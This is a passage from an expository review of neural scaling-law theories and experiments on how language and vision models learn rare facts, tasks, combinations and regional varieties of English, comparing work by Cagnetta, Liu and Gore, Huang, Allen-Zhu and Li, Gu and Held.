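The argument holds in a weaker form. A company with a million hours of recorded driving would need between 250 billion and 14 trillion hours, so collecting more of the same data would still be a poor plan. Mobileye has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells an alternative to purely end-to-end driving, in which one network learns the whole task from recordings. The essay ends with a pointer to the company's approach.

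### Exponents from the statistics of text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) also compare a signal with noise in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, but their noise comes from estimating patterns in a finite sample of text. They ask how far back the context remains useful to a model predicting the next token.

The first measurement uses pairs of tokens k positions apart. Each entry in a large matrix is the frequency with which one pair occurs at that distance, minus the frequency expected by chance. The matrix's largest singular value measures the strongest pattern at that distance, and it falls roughly as k^(−β). An estimate from D training tokens has sampling noise proportional to 1/√D, so the pattern is detectable only where k^(−β) exceeds 1/√D. The usable context therefore extends back to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2β)).

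The second measurement is conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the next token when the previous k tokens are known. It falls towards its limit as k^(−γ). Inserting the usable context for k gives

excess loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

The formula has no free parameter to fit to the learning curve. Cagnetta and colleagues tested it on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained GPT-2-style models on increasing amounts of each. The last column gives 95% intervals from the first five points of each learning curve.

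| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 0.177–0.195 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 0.132–0.155 |

The agreement is good, though when the fit includes twelve points, the TinyStories interval drops to 0.149–0.175 and barely overlaps the predicted range of 0.172–0.198. With these values, a hundredfold increase in data lengthens the usable context on TinyStories about fourteenfold.

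In a second test, they plotted a separate learning curve for each context length. The curves lay far apart, but dividing the amount of data by k^(2β) and multiplying the loss by k^γ brought them close to a single curve, as the theory predicts. For a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, a β of 0.6 to 0.7 fit better than the measured 0.88, although the overall learning curve still agreed with the prediction.

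The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach. If the model learned to use that context slowly, the slow learning would set the exponent instead, as Cagnetta and colleagues expect for shallow networks. Consistent with the assumption, they found that for contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss approached its limit faster than the formula's overall rate.

Several limitations weaken the test. Long contexts repeat too rarely to count directly, so γ is estimated from the losses of trained language models, and for WikiText from only three points on the curve. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) object in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* that the analysis ignores the irreducible loss. This omission would lower both γ and the measured slope, so the two could agree even if both were too small as exponents for excess loss. The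 models in the experiments could also use only a few tens of tokens of context, far fewer than current models can.

### A fixed exponent near one third

Liu and Gore argue that the statistics of the data don't set the exponent at all. For a model of width m (the number of values that represent each token) with ℓ layers, they propose

L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L_0

Here L_0 is the floor. Changing the data or the architecture changes the coefficients c_D, c_m and c_ℓ, while the exponents stay fixed.

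The data term is based on a derivation in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities proportional to their exponentials. When one token is much more likely than the rest, the model needs large differences between scores. Let s be the overall scale of the scores. Once s is large, one token gets nearly all the probability on most inputs, and those inputs contribute almost no loss. The remaining loss comes from inputs whose top two tokens still have nearly equal scores, and the share of these inputs is proportional to 1/s.

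The loss is then proportional to 1/s, and its slope to 1/s². Gradient descent increases s at a rate proportional to the slope, so s³ grows in proportion to training time t, which means s grows as t^(1/3) and the loss falls as t^(−1/3). If the model passes through its data once, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, which gives a data exponent of 1/3. The derivation requires peaked target distributions and a supply of near ties, and it holds only while the model's scores are still much smaller than the target's.

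In a small network with a softmax, Liu and colleagues varied the steepness α of the power law in the inputs, and the loss exponent stayed at 1/3. When they removed the softmax, the exponent became (α − 1)/α, which has the same form as Hutter's. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the softmax's nonlinearity overrides the effect of the frequencies in the data.

For large models, the main evidence comes from Pythia, a public series of language models with saved checkpoints. When Liu and Gore let the exponent vary, they obtained values between 0.31 and 0.37 for four models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Their fits measure time as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so the relation between this measure and the amount of data depends on the developers' choice of learning rate and batch size.

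The theory explains the width term by superposition and the data term by softmax. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the vectors for different features must overlap. In the toy model of Liu, Liu and Gore, the squared overlaps, and with them the loss, fell as 1/m, where m is the width, across many feature-frequency distributions. However, in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) derived width scaling that depends on the Zipf exponent of the tokens, and their predicted curves closely matched experiments on two text collections.

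The origin of the 1/3 exponent is also unsettled. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore trained a small Pythia model to match another model's scores directly, which bypasses the output softmax. The loss still had a tail with an exponent of about 1/3, and the scores inside some attention heads, which use softmax to select earlier tokens, kept growing. They now consider attention the likely bottleneck. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found another supposedly universal exponent, about 1, in a different toy model with superposition.

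Barkeshli and colleagues provide evidence against both the language-statistics and fixed-exponent theories. They trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a graph with no power laws in its structure. The loss still followed a power law in the data, with an average exponent of 0.75, so scaling laws don't require Zipf frequencies. The exponent also varied with the data instead of staying at one third. It was 0.55 for sequences that preserved only the word-pair statistics of web text, and 0.51 for the web text itself. When they refitted the Chinchilla runs separately for each model size, most exponents lay between 0.3 and 0.6. Defenders of a fixed exponent can fairly reply that small networks may not reach the regime their theory describes, but this makes the theory harder to refute.

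Liu and Gore suggest that language statistics may govern early training, when the predicted distributions are still flat, and softmax may govern later training. This could explain why the exponents for small corpora (0.14 to 0.19) are lower than those for Chinchilla (0.28 to 0.37), but so could different treatment of the floor.

### A region 100 times rarer

Suppose one kind of input has a probability of one in 10,000 and another has a probability of one in a million. Under both simple coverage and the distance-based theory for smooth targets, the второй kind needs 100 times as much data as the first to reach the same error. Under the noise theory, it needs 10,000 times as much, provided both probabilities are below 1/d.

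| Theory | Exponent of average loss | Data for a case 100 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple coverage | (z − 1)/z | 100 times |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | (z − 1)/(2z) | 10,000 times |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | γ/(2β) | no prediction |
| Liu and Gore | 1/3 | no prediction |

In both theories that make a prediction, the average error when the network learns a case is roughly the total probability of all rarer cases. The noise theory makes learning take longer but doesn't change the order in which cases are learned. For z = 2, both theories predict that the rarer case's relative error peaks about ten times higher than the more common case's. A plot of rare error against average error would therefore look much the same for both, and only a plot against the amount of data could distinguish them.

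The theory of Cagnetta's team describes a whole corpus, not regions within it, but its signal-to-noise rule can be extended to them. A pattern that occurs only in a region of probability p contributes to the corpus-wide statistics in proportion to p. If its tokens are also common elsewhere, the noise stays the same and the data needed grow as 1/p², so a hundredfold drop in p multiplies them by 10,000. If its tokens occur almost exclusively in the region, the noise shrinks as √p and the same drop multiplies the data needed by only 100. How much extra data a rare pattern requires therefore depends on whether the learner can separate rare material from common material, which is also the weak point in the Mobileye argument.

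Liu and Gore's hypothesis also covers only average loss, not loss in individual regions. If excess loss fell with an exponent of 1/3 in every region, the ratio between regions would stay constant, but the theory doesn't specify that ratio. If a region's progress depended only on the number of its own examples, a region 100 times rarer would have about 4.6 times the excess loss (100^(1/3)) and would need 100 times as much data to reach the same level. The superposition model gives some reason to expect a further disadvantage for rare regions, since Liu and colleagues found that the vectors of less frequent features overlapped more. That result concerns model width, so more data might not remove the disadvantage.

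### An experiment to separate them

Artificial data would allow a direct test, because the experimenter knows every frequency and every floor. The experimenter could plant cases with probabilities p from one in a thousand to one in a million, then train the same network on two versions of the data, one with fixed labels on the common examples and the other with coin-flip labels on them. The measurement for each planted case would be how many training examples the network needs before it answers reliably. Coverage theory predicts that this number grows as 1/p in both versions. The noise theory predicts 1/p² with coin-flip labels, for cases rarer than 1/d, and a much weaker dependence on p with fixed labels. Since the argument concerns plain SGD, the test should also include the optimisers that developers use.

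Changing the frequency exponent z would test the fixed-exponent hypothesis. If z is lowered from 2 to 1.25, the exponent of the average excess loss should drop from 0.5 to 0.2 under coverage theory and from 0.25 to 0.1 under the noise theory, but stay at one third if Liu and Gore are right. Testing at z = 1.5 would not distinguish their hypothesis from coverage theory, which also gives one third there. To test the theory based on language statistics, one could generate text in which correlations fade faster with distance while token frequencies and conditional entropies stay the same.

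The random walks of Barkeshli's team come close to such a test. The correct next-step probabilities are known at every node of the graph, so the lowest achievable loss can be calculated exactly, and the published average loss could be split by how often the walk visits each node. But on their unbiased graphs, rarely visited nodes also have fewer neighbours and so less to learn. A clean test would have to vary visit frequency and number of neighbours separately.

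## Experiments with planted facts, rare tasks and withheld combinations

Several research groups have already run experiments close to the one just proposed. They invent a fact or a task and train otherwise identical models on datasets that differ only in how often it appears. The effect of frequency is harder to isolate in natural text. A minor politician appears on fewer web pages than a president, but those pages may also be vaguer or contradict one another, and any of these differences could cause a model's mistakes about the politician. Experimenters can control combinations in the same way, for example by including many blue objects and many hearts in the training set but no blue heart.

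### Which tasks a small network gives up

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues used planted tasks in *Why Larger Models Learn More* to find out what a network leaves unlearned when it can't learn everything. Their artificial data mixed 32 tasks, each requiring the network to predict numbers from random inputs. Each task depended on its own separate set of features. The frequency of task k was proportional to k^(−β). A feature's strength is how much its task's error falls once the network represents it, and the strength of each task's j-th feature was proportional to j^(−2). All the tasks passed through one hidden layer of width N, so the network had room for at most N features.

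Huang and colleagues proved that the average error is lowest when the network keeps the N features with the highest utility:

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

Suppose that β = 1. The first feature of the tenth most common task then has a relative utility of 1/10, while the third and fourth features of the most common task have relative utilities of 1/9 and 1/16. The network should therefore learn three features of the most common task before any feature of the tenth. For the rarest of the 32 tasks, even the first feature has a lower utility than 43 features of other tasks and ties with two more, so a network needs a width of about 45 before it has room for any part of that task.

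The trained networks followed this ranking closely. In a simpler version with one feature per task, a network of width N learned roughly the N most common tasks and nothing about the rest. When the tasks also differed in complexity, utility still predicted the order of learning, but frequency alone no longer did.

When Huang and colleagues extended some of the main runs from 100,000 steps to a million, the network still did no better than a constant guess on the tasks that had not fitted into it. Hutter's memorising learner, which has unlimited storage, eventually learns every item, but in these experiments a rare task can stay unlearned however many examples the network gets, even though the same network could learn it if it were common.

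### Learning and overwriting

Each rare example moves the shared layer slightly towards the features of its task, and the common examples that follow can move it back. In the smallest case that Huang and colleagues analysed, two tasks compete for a single hidden unit. If the unit already serves the common task and a rare example tilts it slightly towards the rare one, each common example then shrinks the tilt by a factor of about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, only 13% of the tilt remains after 100 common examples. A wide layer has room for the features that the common tasks need. Once it has learned them, the common tasks produce only weak gradients, so the change made by a rare example lasts until the next one.

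To test this, they withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then inserted enough examples in one batch to restore its overall frequency. Narrow networks learned some of the task at each insertion and forgot it before the next, while wide networks retained most of what they had learned and improved with later insertions. The total number of rare examples was the same throughout, so the differences between schedules were due to spacing alone.

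They then repeated the work with OLMo, an openly published language model design. They trained models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text with invented tasks mixed in. They picked 100 random tokens and assigned each a number from 0 to 99, but never gave the models these numbers. In the comparison task, the model is given two of the tokens and must predict a label for whether the first token's number is smaller. In the addition task, it must predict the token whose number is the sum, keeping only the last two digits. They reserved half of each task's 10,000 possible pairs for testing, so a model can pass the test only by inferring the hidden numbers or something equivalent.

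The planted frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10^(−3) down to 2.4 × 10^(−8). At the lowest, one example appeared every ten batches, or about 5,000 in a run of 50,000 batches. Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones. On the addition task, only the larger models solved the reserved pairs, and only when the task was frequent enough.

A model's loss on general text reliably indicated its loss on the planted comparison task only when the task appeared above a certain frequency. At frequencies between 2.4 × 10^(−6) and 2.4 × 10^(−5), models of every size followed roughly the same curve of task loss against general loss. At 2.4 × 10^(−7), or one example per batch, the curves separated. The smaller models levelled off one after another, each at a different task loss, while their general loss kept falling. Two models with the same general loss could then differ a good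 deal on the task.

Spacing also affected the language models. When Huang's team planted N examples every N batches, task loss was higher for large N, although small gaps made almost no difference. They also measured the similarity between the gradients from ordinary text and the direction that improves the comparison task, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction. In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, so ordinary text kept changing the relevant neurons at random. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it averaged less than 0.0001, with a spread of 0.02.

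These measurements are relevant to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument that noise from ambiguous common examples slows the learning of rare ones. No model can fully predict ordinary text, so its gradients never vanish, but in the larger model they hardly disturbed the planted task. Interference occurs in small models, and greater width suppresses much of it. However, the measurements cover only the most responsive neurons in one layer. The experiments also don't establish whether the number of examples needed grows as 1/p or 1/p² as a task becomes rarer.

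### How many facts a model can hold

Facts also compete for space in a model. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They generated biographies of invented people, giving each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and trained language models only on these biographies. Because the details are random, no biography helps to predict another, and each is known to contain 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. Allen-Zhu and Li could then use a model's loss on these details to calculate the minimum number of bits it had stored.

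Researchers trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. The best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. At these rates, a model with 100 million parameters could hold about 3.8 million biographies after 1,000 exposures and about half as many after 100.

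An exposure here is one statement of the fact, usually in new wording. Models trained on the same wording each time still stored almost as many bits, but earlier work by the same researchers had found that models could hardly use knowledge learned this way to answer questions.

Differences between model designs also depended on how often each fact appeared in training. With 1,000 exposures per fact, the GPT-2, LLaMA and Mistral designs all stored about the same amount. With 100, the LLaMA and Mistral designs stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2.

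*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter for the constant and cites an estimate of 3.6 by Morris and colleagues. Extrapolating from invented biographies to real knowledge is much less certain. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined, whereas Lu and colleagues, also cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimate that learning all the facts in the Wikidata database would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The two collections differ in size and content, but the gap between the estimates is still a reason to be cautious about the extrapolation.

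Real training data also contains more than facts. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with junk text, using seven junk tokens for every useful one. They reported the loss of capacity relative to the baseline of about 1 bit after 100 exposures without junk, which gives the approximate values in the last column.

| Exposures per fact | Bits per parameter, biographies only | Bits per parameter, with junk |
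|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 300 | not given | 0.33 |
| 600 | not given | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.77 |

Junk data reduced the amount of useful knowledge the model stored twentyfold when each fact appeared 100 times in training, but less than threefold when each appeared 1,000 times. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful text, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, the twentyfold loss shrank to twofold, even though the facts appeared no more often. As in the signal-to-noise arguments, learning rare material depends heavily on whether the model can distinguish it from the surrounding text.

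### A threshold that more training doesn't remove

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) replaced the junk with ordinary web text and found abrupt thresholds in recall. They trained Pythia models on a mixture in which invented biographies made up a share r of the tokens. A 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies in the mixture, recalled almost nothing for r up to 0.25, and its accuracy started to climb only above 0.3. A 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies stayed near zero up to r = 0.3 and reached 80% accuracy at r = 0.4.

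The biographies made up 30% of the training text, but they covered 320,000 people, so each one was only about a millionth of the text. The small model had enough capacity to store them all. If the details were as varied as those of Allen-Zhu and Li, the 320,000 biographies would contain under 20 million bits in total, and at 2 bits per parameter the model could hold about 140 million.

At r = 0.2, Gu and colleagues trained the small model sixteen times longer, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy was still close to zero. The number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to 1/r for shares above 0.4, and much faster for shares below 0.4. At r = 0.25, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as a power law fitted to larger shares had predicted.

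Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. Suppose a model can store M bits in total. One more bit spent on a planted fact lowers the average loss by the fact's frequency f, because the saving applies only when the fact comes up. The same bit spent on web text lowers the loss by the slope of the web-text scaling law. If the loss on web text is C + A × M^(−α), that slope is αA × M^(−(α+1)). An ideal model spends nothing on the fact unless f exceeds the slope, which gives

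threshold frequency ∝ M^(−(α+1))

A larger model has less to gain from using extra capacity on web text, so storing rarer facts becomes worthwhile. To test the predicted relationship, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups of different frequency and found the most common group on which accuracy was below 80%. The frequency of this group was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152, whereas the theory predicts an exponent of 1.283 from the measured α of 0.283. A model ten times larger can therefore learn facts about 14 times rarer according to the measurement, or 19 times rarer according to the theory. In released models from the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, the popularity at which questions became answerable also fell roughly as a power of model size, though the exponent differed between families.

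The theory also predicts that removing some facts can increase the number a model learns, because each remaining fact then takes up a larger share of the same text. Gu and colleagues confirmed this with the 410-million-parameter model. When they kept 56% of the 1.28 million biographies, the model's accuracy over the full set was about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy fell back to nearly zero.

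The amount of training data, D, doesn't appear in the formula for this threshold, whereas in coverage theory the threshold depends only on D. Both limits can apply at once, so that a fact must occur enough times for the model to have seen it and also make up a large enough share of the mixture to be worth storing. More data from the same source relaxes only the first condition. If developers increase model size and data in proportion, as the Chinchilla paper recommends, the storage threshold falls slightly faster than 1/D and the coverage threshold falls as 1/D, so both keep reaching rarer facts. If they train a small model on ever more data to make it cheap to run, only the coverage threshold falls. The relative error of facts below the storage threshold then grows without limit for as long as the average error keeps falling.

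The packing argument assumes an ideal learner, unaffected by the timing of examples. Timing did matter in Huang's experiments with gaps, so storage can't be the full explanation. The two accounts still agree on the ranking rule, since both weight a case's frequency by how much the model gains from learning it. Both are harder to reconcile with Allen-Zhu and Li's result that 1,000 exposures overcame most of the damage from junk, when 3,000 were not enough in web text. One possible reason is that web text, unlike junk, always contains something more useful for a small model to learn.

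### More images or more combinations

The biographies have no parts that a model could recombine, whereas a model shown a cow on a beach can draw on what it knows about cows and beaches. This ability is called compositional generalisation. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) defines it narrowly for language, as learning from examples how sentence structure determines meaning and then interpreting unseen structures.

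Early evidence on scale was discouraging. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes experiments by Qiu and colleagues, who had language models of increasing size translate sentences into a formal representation. With fine-tuning, accuracy on new combinations stayed flat or fell as the models grew. When the models learned from examples in the prompt instead, accuracy rose with size, but smaller fine-tuned models still did better. These experiments varied model size and do not show how a different set of training combinations would have affected accuracy.

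Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the data. Their images have two labelled properties, such as colour and shape, each with n possible values, which gives an n × n grid of possible pairs. In training, each value appears in k of its n pairs, and the test uses the remaining pairs. With this design, the volume of data (the number of images per pair) can be varied independently of its diversity (the number of different pairs).

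The test of volume used n = 3 and k = 1 and increased the training set fourfold, for some datasets from 7,500 to 30,000 images. The networks did almost perfectly on familiar pairs, but accuracy on new ones remained 60–80% lower. However, k = 1 is an extreme setting. Every red object might be a square and every square red, so a network can name the shape from the colour alone without making a mistake in training. Additional red squares can't correct this. The result rules out volume as a substitute for diversity when two properties always coincide, but it is weaker evidence about data in which they usually do.

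More diverse training data greatly improved accuracy on new pairs. Networks that had seen fewer than 10% of the pairs did no better than chance on new ones. Between 25% and 75%, accuracy reached 60–80%, and above 75% it exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. In another test, Uselis and colleagues also improved accuracy by increasing the number of values per property while keeping the number of images fixed. They chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on the test pairs, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

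They also looked at how the networks represented images internally. In the networks that generalised well, the representation of a pair was close to a sum of one vector for the colour and one for the shape. Such a structure makes new pairs easy:

blue circle = red circle + blue square − red square

Uselis and colleagues proved that if a network's representation is perfectly additive and has enough dimensions to keep the vectors independent, k = 2 is enough to generalize to every unseen pair. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, training on 200 pairs would cover the other 9,800. But in their experiments, networks developed a strongly additive representation only after seeing more than three quarters of the pairs. The theorem applies to networks that already have this structure, and learning it can take far more pairs.

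### How many combinations are enough

Real data cannot be expected to include the required three quarters of all combinations. Uselis and colleagues found that most pairs of nouns and adjectives never occurred together in LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion with far smaller shares of the possible combinations.

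The tasks combine up to K modules out of M. Each module is a table of weights, and adding the chosen tables together defines a small network. Given an input and a description of the task, the model must produce that network's output. Accuracy on unseen tasks rose as the number of possible tasks grew, even when 99% of the possible tasks were withheld from training. Good accuracy was defined as explaining more than 95% of the variation in the correct outputs, and the number of training tasks needed to reach it grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. With 16 modules and up to three per task, sufficiently large networks explained 95% or more of the variation for six ways of specifying the task, including giving a few worked examples instead of a description.

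The "data" that Redhardt and colleagues scaled were distinct combinations. They drew unlimited fresh inputs for every training task, so volume was never scarce. Both their experiment and that of Uselis and colleagues therefore found that diversity matters, although the title of the Redhardt paper suggests a conflict.

The gap between 75% and 1% is also smaller than it looks. Choosing six modules out of 32 gives about 906,000 combinations, so even with 99% of them withheld, each module appears in about 1,700. In a grid of ten colours and ten shapes with k = 2, each colour appears with only two shapes. The number of different combinations in which the model sees each part during training is probably a better guide than the share of combinations covered. Redhardt's model also receives a description of the parts, while an image classifier has to learn to tell colour from shape.

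Generalisation also depends on which combinations are missing. Redhardt and colleagues found that it suffered when some modules never appeared in training, and when the modules fell into groups that never mixed. They proved that in the second case different rules can produce identical training data, so no learner can be sure of finding the right one. Making a few modules especially common did not hurt generalisation, but making a few especially rare noticeably reduced it, even when their combinations were not a problem.

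Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, give the most exact account of how much evidence a model needs. Their basic task applies two random lookup tables in turn:

answer = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

Suppose that two different pairs (x₁, x₂) have the same entry in the first table. They must then give the same answer with every third token. A learner that has seen them agree in several contexts can treat them as interchangeable and carry an answer from one to the other. Chang and colleagues call an input covered if a chain of such swaps connects it to a training example, where each swap rests on at least k shared contexts. (This k measures evidence and is unrelated to the k of the image grid.)

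With 50 tokens, 5,000 training examples were enough to cover every test input at k = 1, but a GPT-2 model needed about 20,000. That is roughly a third of the approximately 61,000 combinations that use only familiar table entries. By that point, each pair (x₁, x₂) had appeared with about 11 of its roughly 35 possible third tokens. Inputs with more shared contexts became reliable much sooner in training, while uncovered inputs stayed at the chance level of about 1 in 50 throughout.

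Chang and colleagues proved that a learner limited to such swaps needs examples in proportion to n^c, apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and c = 2.5 − 0.5/k. The measured exponent was 2.26, close to the 2.25 predicted for k = 2. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the table entries by 4, the data needed by about 4.8 and the possible combinations by 8. As the vocabulary grows, the required share of combinations therefore falls, as in Redhardt's experiments, but the number of examples needed per table entry rises.

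| What the experimenters increased | Effect on withheld combinations |
|---|---|
| Images per pair, fourfold (Uselis and colleagues) | Accuracy still 60–80% below that on familiar pairs |
| Share of pairs seen, from under 10% to over 75% (Uselis and colleagues) | From chance to above 90% on most datasets |
| Number of distinct tasks (Redhardt and colleagues) | Accuracy rises, even with 99% of tasks withheld |
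| Size of network (Redhardt and colleagues) | Accuracy rises if there are enough training tasks |
| Size of GPT-2, from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters (Chang and colleagues) | Data exponent unchanged |

The results in the last two rows are compatible, although they appear to disagree. A network must be large enough to represent the modules, and several of Redhardt's networks were too small. Chang and colleagues used models that could already represent the tables, so making them larger did not change how the need for data grew.

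For some task structures, larger models and more data are not enough. Chang and colleagues made the second table depend on x₂ directly as well as through the first, so pairs with the same intermediate result were no longer interchangeable. GPT-2 then failed to generalise fully even with 50,000 of the 61,000 combinations, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did little better. Training the model to write down the intermediate results lowered the data exponent for a three-table task from 2.58 to 1.76, but did not remove this failure.

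### From small constructed tasks to large models

The largest models in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and most were far smaller. If Gu's power law continues to hold, the threshold frequency falls by a factor of 200 to 370 between a model with 70 million parameters and one with 7 billion, so the larger model may easily learn a fact that the smaller one does not learn. Developers often use small models to choose training data for large ones, and Gu and colleagues warn that these tests may provide little or no information about a small, specialised part of the data.

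Planted facts are also unrelated to one another, like the items in Hutter's model. A rare disease often resembles a common one, so a model can transfer some of what it learned about the common one. The experiments therefore probably make rare cases look harder than they are. But they also make rare cases look easier in another way, because the training text states each fact plainly and many times, while a real page may only imply it.

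The sharp thresholds come from experiments with uniform data. Real facts differ in difficulty and in how much they help a model predict other text, so each should have its own threshold, and average accuracy over many facts would rise gradually with frequency. The smooth relation between frequency and accuracy found in surveys is therefore compatible with models learning individual facts abruptly.

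For combinations, the main obstacle is measuring coverage. Redhardt and colleagues could control coverage because they had written the rules that generated the data, and nobody has such rules for photographs or web text. Chang and colleagues deliberately used random lookup tables to remove shortcuts that exist in natural tasks. For instance, a model that knows the order of two numbers doesn't matter in addition needs only half the examples. The data requirements they measured apply to one way of generalising, and large language models may have others that need less data.

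Tests on pre-trained models narrow the gap a little. Uselis and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of image models. With these classifiers, CLIP and DINOv2 exceeded 90% accuracy on new pairs for some properties, such as colour or orientation, but no model they tested did so for all properties. Every model improved when the classifiers were trained on more varied pairs. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends controlled tests from GPT-2-style models to Gemma 3-1B and Llama 3-8B, and measures on a continuous scale how evenly the training data cover the parts.

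Constructed tasks are most useful when they rule out an explanation. If a model learns a planted task at one frequency but not at a tenth of that frequency, it is able to represent the task, so the failure must come from the training mixture or the learning process. A wrong answer about a real rare disease doesn't allow that inference, because the training data may have lacked the information, or the model may have failed to retain it or to combine it with the patient's symptoms.

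## Model series trained at increasing scale: which groups of inputs gain

Researchers can control the scale of training, though they can't set how often real training text covers contract law or Nigerian English the way they can with planted facts. They train many models with the same recipe and increasing amounts of computation, then test every model on the same groups of inputs. A curve fitted to each group shows how fast its loss falls, and comparing the slopes of two groups shows whether the gap between them narrows or widens. Groups of natural text differ in more than frequency, so the slopes alone don't reveal why one group gains faster.

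### Academic subjects converge

Held and colleagues, who introduced the ratio formula for comparing groups of text, trained 255 language models, 85 on each of three corpora. Common Pile contains only openly licensed and public-domain text, including many academic papers and legal documents. DCLM Baseline is filtered web text, and Nemotron-CC combines web text with synthetic rephrasings. The training budgets ranged from 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations. At about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio usually drawn from the Chinchilla paper, these budgets would train models ranging from roughly 90 million parameters on 2 billion tokens to 900 million parameters on 18 billion tokens.

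At each budget, Held and colleagues tried several combinations of model size and token count and kept the best. They then fitted the ratio formula to each group and a baseline group, with computation in place of data. They interpreted a slope only when its sign was statistically significant in a bootstrap test, which refits the curve to resampled data.

The test of academic knowledge was MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, with science and technology subjects (STEM) as the baseline. Except where noted below, the humanities, which here include law and philosophy, started furthest behind on all three corpora. The gap narrowed on each corpus.

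| Training corpus | Humanities gap to STEM at 10^18 operations | Gap at 10^20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 29% | within 5% |
| DCLM Baseline | 21% | 12% |
| Nemotron-CC | 21% | 4% |

Social sciences and a mixed category that includes health and business started 4% to 19% behind STEM and ended level with it or within 5% of it.

On Nemotron-CC, the STEM loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 and the humanities loss from 3.16 to a fitted 1.61, so the relative error (humanities divided by STEM) fell from 1.29 to 1.03. These losses imply compute scaling exponents of about 0.10 for STEM and 0.15 for the humanities, which means the weaker group improved faster. If both trends continued, the curves would cross at about twice the largest budget, and the humanities loss would then be the lower of the two. Because a power law in the ratio cannot level off at 1, the fit is good evidence of convergence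 within the measured range but not of lasting equality beyond it.

It is also unclear how much of the convergence is due to coverage. Common Pile contains far more legal text than the web corpora, yet the smallest models trained on it had the largest humanities gap. The fitted curves have no separate floor for each subject, so the starting gap may partly reflect harder questions or answers of a different length.

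### Regional Englishes drift apart

The second comparison used the International Corpus of English, which contains about a million words for each national variety, collected to a common plan. Held and colleagues used the written part and took US English as the baseline. Loss fell for every variety, but the gap to US English widened for some and narrowed for others.

| Variety | Change in the gap to US English per tenfold increase in computation |
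|---|---|
| Canada | narrows by 0.3–0.5% |
| Singapore | roughly constant |
| Nigeria | widens by 0.3–0.8% |
| Sri Lanka | widens by 0.5–0.9% |

These changes, given as ranges across the three training corpora, are small. The largest current models use more than 10^25 operations, at least five further factors of ten. If the Nigerian trend continued that far, the gap would grow by another 1.5 to 4 percentage points. A small trend can still change which group is worst off. On DCLM Baseline, the curves for Canada and Sri Lanka cross at about 3 × 10^19 operations, so a test of small models would have given the wrong order for large ones.

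Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. On Common Pile, Singapore reportedly starts slightly behind Nigeria and ends about three points ahead, but the reported slopes would change the gap between them by less than two points over the whole range.

The slopes correlated strongly with the estimated number of English speakers online in each country when the corpus was collected (r = 0.82 to 0.84, depending on the training corpus). A tenfold larger online population was associated with a slope that was better by 0.3 to 0.4% per tenfold increase in computation. The starting gaps showed no clear correlation with population. This pattern would be expected if coverage determined how quickly a variety improves, but with only ten varieties, a correlation of 0.83 has a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.96. The results for the three training corpora aren't independent tests, because they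 all use the same countries and population figures. The number of English speakers online is also only a proxy for how much of their writing is in the training data.

### More tokens or larger models

These runs increased model size and data together, but Held and colleagues also varied them separately in a further test on the regional texts. When they trained a 40-million-parameter model on more tokens, it improved on all varieties, and the gaps to US English stayed almost exactly the same. When they enlarged the model and kept the amount of data fixed, the gaps changed much as they had in the main experiment.

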